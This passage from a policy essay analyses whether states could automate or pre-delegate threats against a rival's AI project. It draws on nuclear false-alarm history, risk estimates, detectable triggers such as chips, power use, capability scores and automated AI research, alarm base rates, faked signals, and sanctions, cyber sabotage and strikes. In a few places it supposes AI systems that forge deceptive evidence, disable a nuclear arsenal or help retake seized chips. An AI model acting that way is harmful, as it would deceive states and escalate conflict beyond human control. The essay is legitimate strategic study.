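Soviet officers seem to have had the opposite habit. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the others recognised the order as a mistake. He thinks the warning system's poor reputation made operators more careful with it. Their caution was fortunate, but officers who ignore false orders might also ignore a real one, which is the always/never dilemma again.

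### People make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people caused many of these disasters. On the Vincennes, the recorded altitude and identification signal would have given a computer less reason to fire than the crew had. People can also fail to act when they should. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired in defence. The captain of the Vincennes had that case in mind a year later.

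A 2002 air collision is a clear case in which an automatic warning system was right. A passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The system instructed the passenger crew to climb, but a human controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, and the collision killed 71 people. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots should follow the system over a controller.

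The aircraft collision-avoidance system had a narrow job, measured the other aircraft's position directly, and had years of ordinary traffic to learn from, whereas a system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulations. Pilots can also usually recover after following a mistaken instruction to climb, but leaders could not undo a mistaken missile strike.

Automation is most clearly useful when it can stop an attack but not start one. A computer could have compared the position of Flight 752 with the airport's departure schedule, or blocked any launch without a code from headquarters. But such locks, like an override, make a threat that others already doubt even less believable.

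### Estimates of the yearly risk

Several researchers have tried to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war from this history. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba. One of them did, which gives about a 2% chance of such a crisis each year. He then guessed that a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the three figures gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. His estimate includes both deliberate escalation and accidents, but only when they happen through such a crisis.

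*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly chance of nuclear war from false alarms alone. It combines the rate of serious alarms in American data with assumptions about how often leaders would believe one and launch. The average estimate is about 2% a year, with a 90% range from roughly 0.02% to 7%. The average falls to about 1% if a false alarm could cause a war only during a crisis. Podvig would presumably put the Soviet share of the risk much lower, since he thinks Moscow would have waited for explosions before launching.

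Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of war is 1% each year, the chance of war within twenty years is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). The two ends of the 2013 range give 0.4% and 77%, so the estimates support almost any conclusion about the level of danger. They are more useful for comparing policies. If removing a human check raised the yearly risk from 1% to 3%, the risk over twenty years would rise from 18% to 46%.

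These studies assume that people review the alarms, so they do not directly measure the danger of an automatic system. They also do not apply to systems that respond without nuclear weapons, where mistakes might be more frequent but less deadly.

### How much the record leaves out

The record of false alarms is incomplete. Hart and Goldwater found that, before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers, though its staff thought such errors happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should fix the problems "with a minimum of publicity". Petrov kept silent for ten years, and Podvig says that almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available. Podvig is fairly confident that the worst Soviet cases are known, but this is hard to check.

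Some of the stories are probably also exaggerated. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979 with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. The times and numbers seem to fit the alarm of June 1980 better, so Gates may have confused the dates and got other details wrong. Exaggerating the 1995 alarm would have helped Yeltsin remind the West of Russia's arsenal, and would have helped Russia's missile defence officers, who were resisting a reorganisation, show how useful they were.

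Even when the facts are clear, people can disagree about what an averted disaster shows. Brown thought the alarm of November 1979 showed that the system worked, because people caught the error in time. The political scientist Scott Sagan saw signs of a badly designed organisation that was reluctant to learn, and the faulty chip seven months later gives his view some support. Statistics can't settle the disagreement, because even after 147 signals without a mistaken launch, the true rate of fatal errors could be as high as 2% per signal.

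Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a serious confrontation, because officers would have been more ready to believe them. Petrov relied partly on his belief that an attack was unlikely without a preceding crisis, and he could not have reasoned that way during one. A state that automates a threat would probably switch the system on during a confrontation, so a record of false alarms mostly from quieter times is likely to understate the danger.

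## Whether an AI project can supply a reliable trigger

Missile warning systems detect an event that seldom happens in peacetime and resembles little else. A state that wanted to commit itself to attacking an AI project would have to detect something much less distinctive. Its trigger would have to be visible before the project succeeded, and rare enough in ordinary business that it nearly always meant danger. The table compares five candidate triggers.

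| Trigger | What a rival could observe | How a developer could hide it or split it up | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Buildings, cooling equipment, chip sales | Underground halls or many small sites | Data centres that serve customers |
| Electricity use | Power lines, utility records | Private generators or several grid connections | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
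| A large training run | Patterns of power use, leaked plans | Spreading the run over several sites | Training a harmless model |
| Measured capabilities | Test scores of released models | Keeping the best models in-house | A better commercial product |
| AI that automates AI research | Company reports, stolen documents | Secrecy, or leaving a person nominally in charge | Researchers using AI as a tool |

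The triggers near the top are the easiest to see from outside, but they are less closely connected to the danger than those near the bottom.

### Chips and electricity

Developers train their most advanced models on many thousands of specialised chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres using more than about 10 megawatts (MW). That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing capacity.

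These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

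Outsiders know less about where AI chips are than about who owns them. The research group Epoch AI has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. They doubt that anyone could rule out the existence of a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state was hiding it.

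Electricity use is also hard to conceal at this scale. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, compares a site several times larger to a small city and notes that power lines large enough to supply it are visible even in public satellite images. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate more than 100 MW, so a government could probably power a large site without connecting it to the grid.

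Other businesses use electricity much as data centres do. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW, and their demand also stays high day and night. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar power lines. An automatic system that relied on electricity use alone could therefore attack a smelter.

Even a complete count of the chips would not show what their owner was doing with them, since the same chips can be used to train a new model and later to answer customers' questions. A trigger based on capacity would punish a rival for being able to start a dangerous project, even if it had not started one. A company could also set off the trigger just by adding chips to serve more customers.

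### Training runs and test scores

A large training run is more closely connected to the danger, but harder to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power measurements may help distinguish the development of a model from its everyday use. An outside government would need spies, hacking or the owner's consent to get detailed measurements. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which weakens this method.

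Experts disagree about how large a training run is too large. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, four of which set a limit above which states should ban runs. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs), a thousandfold difference.

The draft treaty sets the lowest of these limits, and a limit one-tenth as high for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The lower limit matters because a commercial model might need only a modest amount of post-training to become an automated AI researcher. In that case, a trigger tied to large training runs would go off either when the developer trained the original model, long before there was any danger, or not at all.

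A threatener could instead base the trigger on what the models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours. If the threatener set the threshold or measured a model wrongly by a factor of two, the attack would therefore come almost four months early or late, perhaps as long as the lead it is supposed to prevent.

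When a trigger goes off also depends on which skill it tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the results useful. A trigger based on programming might already have gone off, while one based on research judgement could still be far from doing so.

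METR's November report covers public models, which may not be the most capable ones. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. A company that feared an attack could also release a weakened version of its model. A high score is also weak evidence of intentions, because a model that can write software for a bank can also write it for an AI laboratory.

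### How gradually AI is taking over AI research

MAIM's proponents prefer the intelligence recursion as the trigger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, distinguishes this fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists people. Its hypothetical example is a project with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Anyone who could see inside such a project would recognise it as an intelligence recursion, but it is hard to decide when a company that already uses AI for much of its research has begun one.

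OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) shows that the change is uneven. In October, the company's AI agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

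OpenAI's September report, *The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced that the company had achieved an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) adds that agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully in four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

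A threatener could pick a number from this series, such as 80% of tasks completed without help, but nothing special would happen when a company reached it. A trigger set at full autonomy would be clearer but easier to evade, because a company could have an employee approve every experiment. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the employee was supervising the work or just clicking a button.

Anthropic provides a better test because it has set itself a numerical threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will have crossed it when its AI capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

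METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main benchmark gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

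People with access to much of the same information disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own lines:

- In August, the company's public risk report put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain and called a higher figure "plausible", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.
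- Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in the same month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks that it already had.

A foreign intelligence service would normally have less information. It might steal a survey in which employees estimated how much AI helped them, but METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. An automatic system would also have to decide whether to attack based on an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

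Waiting for clearer evidence is risky too. Cotra estimates that AI might have to make researchers about ten times faster to double the overall rate of progress, and that simply extrapolating the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. If that is right, a threatener that waited for proof of full automation might have only a few months to act. One that acted on the first signs would be attacking a company that still depended on its human researchers.

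### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a rival's project has a 1% chance of crossing the forbidden line in any given month. The threatener's monitoring catches 90% of crossings, but also raises an alarm in 5% of the months without a crossing. In 10,000 months there would be 100 crossings, and the system would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 months. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

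If the threat works and the chance of a crossing falls to 0.1% a month, the system would catch nine crossings and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The better the threat works, the less reason the threatener has to believe an alarm. Leaders could take this into account and ask for more evidence, but an automatic response would treat every alarm the same way.

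At this rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If every false alarm led to a strike, a compliant rival would face the same chance of being struck. By the earlier deterrence formula, the chance of punishment needed to deter the rival would then rise from 20% to about 57%.

The threatener could require two independent signals, each as accurate as the first. The system would catch 81 of the 100 crossings instead of 90, but it would raise only about 25 false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 77% of the time. The yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to about 3%. If the threat worked and crossings became rarer, about three quarters of the alarms would again be false.

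Missing a crossing in one month may not matter much if the project runs for a long time and the system gets a new, independent chance to detect it every month. The chance of missing it two months in a row would be under 4%. But if the project needed only a few weeks to produce superintelligence, the system would not get a second chance to detect the crossing.

The two signals are also unlikely to be independent. A new data centre for ordinary customers would show up in both satellite images and electricity records. Suppose that in 1% of months without a crossing, an innocent event sets off both signals, while each signal's overall false alarm rate stays at 5%. An alarm would then be correct about 41% of the time instead of 77%. Combining a physical signal with one from inside the company would help, because a new building would not normally lead a spy to report that AI had taken over the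 research.

All these results depend on a false alarm rate that nobody knows. For 90% of alarms to be right when the chance of a crossing is 0.1% a month, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 10,000 months, or more than 800 years. Engineers can test a smoke detector thousands of times, but they can't test this system that way because there have been very few months in which any company could plausibly have been close to automating AI research. They would have to rely on simulations, as with nuclear attacks.

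### The dispute over red lines

One of Wildeford and Delaney's main objections to MAIM is that it lacks a clear trigger. They point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas no single event in AI development shows that a rival has gone too far. Progress may also be hard to see if developers use hidden or scattered computers. Even if the work is done openly, a foreign government may be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting system is.

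In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly worry that threats of sabotage remain stable only while states can see each other's projects well. They think visibility is probably high today, because advanced training needs thousands of chips, but that this could change. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

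Hendrycks and Khoja answered these objections in September 2025. They argue that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that a recursion is a usable red line because sabotage would clearly be justified once one was under way. If that proved too late, they say, states could agree on earlier red lines and use inspections to check compliance.

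Their more important argument is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Laws often require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word, and people still adjust their behaviour. They consider tax law, which tries to spell everything out, unusually fragile. They accept that a threat to attack any project that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be too vague to be useful. But governments could start with a rough line and make it clearer through regular talks. Delaney similarly says that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably send more of them if it knew nothing would happen.

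This is a good defence of deterrence by leaders who keep control of their decisions, but not of automatic responses. The word "reasonable" is useful in law because a judge can hear both sides and decide afterwards what it means. NATO pilots and their governments can likewise look at what a Russian aircraft is doing before they decide. A machine that attacks by itself needs a precise rule beforehand. If its designers instead let it interpret a vague one, the rival cannot predict what will set it off. A commander with pre-delegated authority could use judgement, but the rival would have to guess how that officer understood the line.

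The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were also divided about red lines. One of them described the central difficulty, which is that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the risk people are worried about. A limit of 100,000 chips is easy to check but is little help in determining whether AI is running the research. An inspector would have little to measure under a rule of "no autonomous self-improvement", although it describes the danger better.

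Inspections would be the most promising way to get a better trigger, and almost all the researchers favoured more transparency. But even when Anthropic invited METR in, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government would be even less willing to open its laboratories to a rival if the findings could automatically set off an attack. Inspectors would probably do better at answering a simple question, such as how many chips a site contains, than at judging how much of the research people still do.

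### Staying just below the line

If a threatener announced that it would attack any site with more than 100,000 H100s, a rival could stop at 95,000. The threat would still have achieved something, provided that the smaller project isn't dangerous. But the rival could also build five sites with 20,000 chips each and connect them, or rent capacity from several companies. The rule would then have to cover all the chips working on the same project, and outsiders would find their number much harder to establish than the size of a building.

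A limit that is safe today may not stay safe, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a dangerous system halves each year. A limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 12,500 after three years and 6,250 after four, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect.

Lower limits also cover many more innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 MW. If each site had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a false alarm, the threatener would expect one false alarm a year from 1,000 sites and 20 from 20,000.

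The threatener could revise the limit every year, but its leaders would then have to decide each time whether they still wanted to threaten war over a smaller project. The rival could lobby them, offer concessions or hope that they would put the decision off, and automation was supposed to remove such hopes. Software could instead lower the limit on a fixed schedule, but the schedule would depend on a forecast of how quickly algorithms will improve. If they improved more slowly than expected, the system would start attacking harmless projects, and if they improved faster, the rival could build a dangerous one without exceeding the limit.

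### Faked signals

Russia, for example, might have a motive to fake the signals that would trigger an automatic strike. Delaney argues that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might even prefer a preventive war. If China had committed itself to an automatic response, Russia could get an American project destroyed without attacking it itself. There is no evidence that Russia plans to do this, but the designers of a trigger would have to consider the possibility.

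Advanced AI could make it easier to forge evidence that a project has met the trigger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn of a "fog of war machine" that would generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI will be able to imitate another country's communications and coding style. They are discussing attackers who want to hide their identity, but the same abilities could produce convincing internal messages in which a company's engineers appear to celebrate their first fully automated research project.

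Companies might also send a false signal without intending to deceive a foreign government. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that AI companies had a financial incentive to exaggerate their progress to investors. A human reader, such as an intelligence analyst, can allow for this exaggeration, but software could do so only if its designers had anticipated it.

Physical signs are much harder to fake than documents. Few countries could build a 100 MW data centre on a rival's territory just to deceive someone, whereas a hacker could plant a forged test result. Requiring both kinds of evidence would not solve the problem for the United States and China, because their existing large data centres would already meet the physical requirement and a forger would have to supply only the documents.

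## Which responses to an AI project could be delegated or automated

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it sets off, so even an unreliable trigger might be good enough for a mild response, such as delaying a shipment of chips. But a response only works as a commitment device if the government can bind itself to it beforehand and show the rival that it has done so.

| Response | Binding it in advance | Showing it to the rival | Recall | Likely effect |
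|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic penalties, such as ending chip sales | Easy, by law or treaty | Easy, because the text is public | Possible at any time | Slower growth, while existing chips keep running |
| Cyber sabotage | Possible, but the attackers must keep their access | Hard, because proof helps the rival defend itself | Possible until the damage occurs | Usually a delay |
| Strikes on power supplies | Possible, by standing order or software | The rival can see the forces but not the orders | Aircraft can turn back, but ballistic missiles cannot | A stoppage until power returns |
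| Strikes on data centres | Possible, by standing order or software | The rival can see the forces but not the orders | Aircraft can turn back, but ballistic missiles cannot | Loss of the site, but not of copies elsewhere |

MIRI distinguishes between denial, which makes a project likely to fail, and punishment, which leaves the project's owner worse off even if the project succeeds. Cutting off trade is mostly punishment, while sabotage and strikes are mostly denial. Strategists often consider denial more stable, but it has to make failure almost certain. Punishment is easier to automate, but a government that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance may not care much about lost trade.

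### Economic penalties

Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A law could order customs officials to stop exports of chips and chipmaking machines once a stated trigger occurred. A rival would have little reason to doubt that the officials would obey, since stopping a shipment is unlikely to start a war. If the trigger turned out to be a false alarm, exports could resume.

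A government can only take away something its rival has. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so a threat to end those sales would be stronger if it first allowed more of them.

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could also give itself something to lose by keeping many of its chips in a foreign jurisdiction and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke a promise. They propose this as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals, but the same collateral could back a promise not to start an intelligence recursion. The amount is hard to choose because a government may refuse to put up a large share of its chips, and may be willing to sacrifice a small share for the gains it expects from powerful AI. It might also use that AI to help take the chips back.

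### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In September 2025 the United Nations reimposed sanctions on Iran through a procedure that its supporters had designed to be hard to block. Under a 2015 deal, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council's resolution endorsing the deal also contained a "snapback" procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously breaking its commitments.
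2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the relief.
3. If it passes none, the old sanctions return.

Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto a penalty. Here they could veto only a resolution to prevent the penalty, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The Star's *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reports that a proposal to delay the sanctions' return by another six months also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

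The procedure was only partly automatic, because the three European governments chose when to start it. They had also offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The 2015 resolution limited other governments' power to stop them, but not their own discretion.

The threat of sanctions had not kept Iran within the deal. France's representative said Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019. China's representative blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and put Iran under economic pressure that deprived it of the promised benefits. If that is right, the deal failed partly because Iran had no assurance that complying would protect it from economic pressure. Iran was already suffering economically while it still complied, and making the UN penalty harder to block would not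 have changed that.

Governments could also decline to enforce the sanctions. Russia, China and Iran maintain that the snapback was invalid and that the 2015 resolution expired on schedule in October 2025 (Security Council Report, 2026). In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions, but lost the vote 11 to two (Reuters, *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program*, 2026). Six months later the committee still had no chair or panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

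Iran moved to suspend an agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors after UN sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A penalty against a rival's AI project could have the same drawback, because the rival might expel the inspectors whose reports would trigger the penalty.

An agreement on AI could copy the reversed vote, so that members would stop supplying chips to a violator unless they voted to continue. This cutoff might be easier to enforce than the Iranian sanctions, because few countries can make the best chips. But the members would have to agree on the rule before they knew which of them it would hurt.

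### Cyber sabotage

A government could automate cyber sabotage more fully than a missile strike, because the weapon is software and may already be inside the target. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to a country's military data centres if that country launches a first strike. They suggest that something similar, but operated by people, may already exist because of hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese government.

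As with the hidden software flaw mentioned earlier, an attacker who proved that the sabotage would work, for example by switching off a cooling pump, would show the rival what to repair. This matters less to an attacker with several ways in. If it has four, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 94%. Revealing one in a demonstration lowers that to about 88%, which might be worthwhile if the rival then took the threat seriously. An attacker with only one way in would have none left. Even the attacker with four would lose more than this calculation suggests if the demonstration prompted the rival to inspect all its systems.

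Access can also disappear without any demonstration, because routine updates and new equipment close old routes. Specialists would have to keep finding new ones for as long as the threat lasted. Leaders who lost their nerve could stop paying the specialists, and the rival would know this. Automation would therefore remove less of the leaders' discretion than it appears to.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI notes that the malicious program Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. The owners of a data centre could stop a similar attack from spreading by turning off the power. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. Governments may be willing to carry out this kind of sabotage without any commitment device.

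### What the United States has delegated since 2018

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in August 2018. Potomac Officers Club's *Biden Administration Reviewing Trump-Era Cyber Memorandum* describes it as ending the need for presidential approval of cyber operations outside American networks. *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) describes it more narrowly, as allowing the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for "time-sensitive" operations.

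According to Lawfare, the delegation covers only actions below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impact. Spying on an AI company would presumably fall below that limit. Wrecking a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars might exceed it, and burning out thousands of chips almost certainly would. Outsiders can't be sure, because the memorandum is secret and nobody has publicly defined "time-sensitive".

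The purpose seems to have been to allow faster action. Many military cyber operators had found the earlier rules needlessly restrictive, according to The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools*. Kate Charlet, a former senior Pentagon cyber official, told the paper it made sense to give the defence secretary authority for certain operations, such as quickly stopping a Russian attack on critical infrastructure.

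This is a form of pre-delegation, but it does little to make threats credible. A rival knows that American officials can approve some operations more easily than before, but not which ones. Even Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year, according to MeriTalk. A later president can also change the policy, and the Biden administration ordered a review of it.

### Strikes on data centres and power supplies

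If the alarm was false, an attacker could do less lasting harm by striking a data centre's power supply than by striking the data centre itself, because engineers can repair a damaged line and the computers survive. But a strike on a large transformer could leave the site without grid power for many months, and a shared grid also supplies homes and hospitals. A site with its own generators could keep working. Even a developer that lost a whole data centre might move its work elsewhere, as Amazon advised its customers to do after the Iranian strikes in the Gulf.

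Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated drones much less risky than automated nuclear launches, because conventional weapons do far less damage. This is true of the direct damage, but when the target belongs to a nuclear power, the greater danger is the war that might follow.

Technical limits could make a strike system easier to accept. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that disable themselves outside a permitted area. Such a weapon only has to determine its location, which is much simpler than determining whether a rival has automated its research. A threatener could use such a lock to assure a rival that the weapon could not hit sites outside that area. The rival would still need a way to check that the lock was real and that the threatener was not building identical missiles without it.

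### Whether there is any need to hurry

The designers of nuclear systems used automation and delegation partly because leaders might have only minutes to decide. An AI project takes months or years, so a government would normally have time to check its evidence, consult its allies and talk to the rival.

The last stage might be much faster. Suppose spies discover an intelligence recursion at a random point in its course, and leaders need three days to decide what to do. The chance that the recursion finishes before they decide is about 3% if it lasts 90 days, but 43% if it lasts seven.

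Automation would help in the seven-day case, but only by removing the three days of deliberation. Spies would still need time to discover the recursion, and the attack might take time to work. MIRI considers the point when AI systems capable of a recursion are in use to be the latest possible time to react. It would prefer an earlier threshold, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Leaders would then have time to decide for themselves, though an earlier threshold would also cover more harmless projects.

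A government that has threatened a rival's AI project might also want to act quickly if it expected the rival's AI to disable its forces. MIRI gives the example of a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders similarly feared that a decapitation strike could leave them unable to retaliate.

Such a government might copy Perimeter. That could deter the rival from using its AI to attack, but it would not stop the rival from building the AI. Even the deterrence might fail, because an AI that could disable a nuclear arsenal might also disable the backup system.

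*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves the decision to sabotage to governments and does not rely on automatic sabotage. It supports measures against chip smuggling partly because they keep such decisions with responsible states and away from rogue actors. It also calls for rivals to understand each other's escalation steps, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival ignored milder measures, other states could consider "sober next steps". This assumes that leaders stop to think before each step, which full automation would prevent.

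### Automating the signal but not the strike

A government could automate a mild measure and still let people decide whether to use force. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of this idea in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. In their model, a government does not yet know how much it will care about a future dispute. It commits itself, by law or through an algorithm, to take one visible action if it turns out to be willing to fight and a different one if not. The rival sees the action before deciding whether to go ahead. The government can still fight or back down.

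Without such a rule, a signal has to commit substantial resources to be believable, because a government that would back down could copy a smaller one. A determined government might have to send a whole fleet to distinguish itself. If the rule already sets who does what, even a small action, such as moving one ship, conveys the same information.

The rule can also reverse the usual meaning of a costly action. Suppose the action costs one unit and the government thinks it has an 80% chance of turning out to be determined. If only determined governments take the action, the average cost is 0.8. If only governments that would back down take it, the average cost is 0.2, and the rival learns just as much because doing nothing then signals determination.

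Sawada and colleagues find that when the penalty for backing down is too small to prevent bluffing, this design serves the threatening government better than tying its hands and leads to war less often. With a large enough penalty, tying its hands serves the government better but can also make war more likely. The penalty for backing down from a threat against an AI project may well be too small, which favours this design.

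In the earlier worked example, the rival stops if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20%, and leaders strike 10% of the time. Suppose that means one government in ten would certainly strike and the other nine never would.

| | Rival stops | Project finishes | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cannot tell the governments apart | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| A binding rule reveals which government it faces | 10% | 90% | 0% |

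In this example, the rule prevents every strike, because the rival stops whenever it would have been hit. But just as many projects finish as would without it. The rule only reveals how determined a government already is, whereas an automatic strike is meant to change what a reluctant government will do.

Such a rule would also be hard to write, because an algorithm can't detect whether a president will follow through, and one who would back down has good reason to appear determined. The rule would have to rely on something harder to fake, such as a vote by the legislature to authorise force. Sawada and colleagues point to existing arrangements that come close, including DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, which links levels of threat to planned and costly actions. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara told colleagues that the Russians would notice immediately if American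 forces reduced their alert.

### Votes, delays and expiry dates

Governments could also require several officials to agree before a strike. Suppose each of three officials would independently want to strike 10% of the time if the rival had really crossed the line and 1% of the time if the alarm was false.

| Rule | Strike after a real crossing | Strike after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 1% |
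| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| The strike goes ahead unless all three agree to stop it | 27% | 3% |

Requiring two of the three officials to approve reduces false alarms by a factor of more than 30, but it makes an already doubtful threat less than a third as likely to be carried out. Extra approvals work better when officials are willing to act. If each official would strike 60% of the time after a real crossing, at least two of the three would approve about 65% of the time.

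The last rule uses the reversed vote from the Iranian sanctions. It raises the chance of a strike above the 20% that the rival in the earlier example needed to see. But few governments would accept a rule that lets one official start a war by refusing to stop it, even if the other two were sure the alarm was false. The officials are also unlikely to be independent, since they would read the same intelligence and a president could dismiss anyone who held out.

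A delay between the alarm and the response gives people time to find mistakes and gives the rival time to comply. The 30 days in the Iranian procedure served both purposes. But if spies discover a 90-day recursion at a random point, a response delayed by 30 days comes too late a third of the time. The rival can also use the delay to copy its models to other sites.

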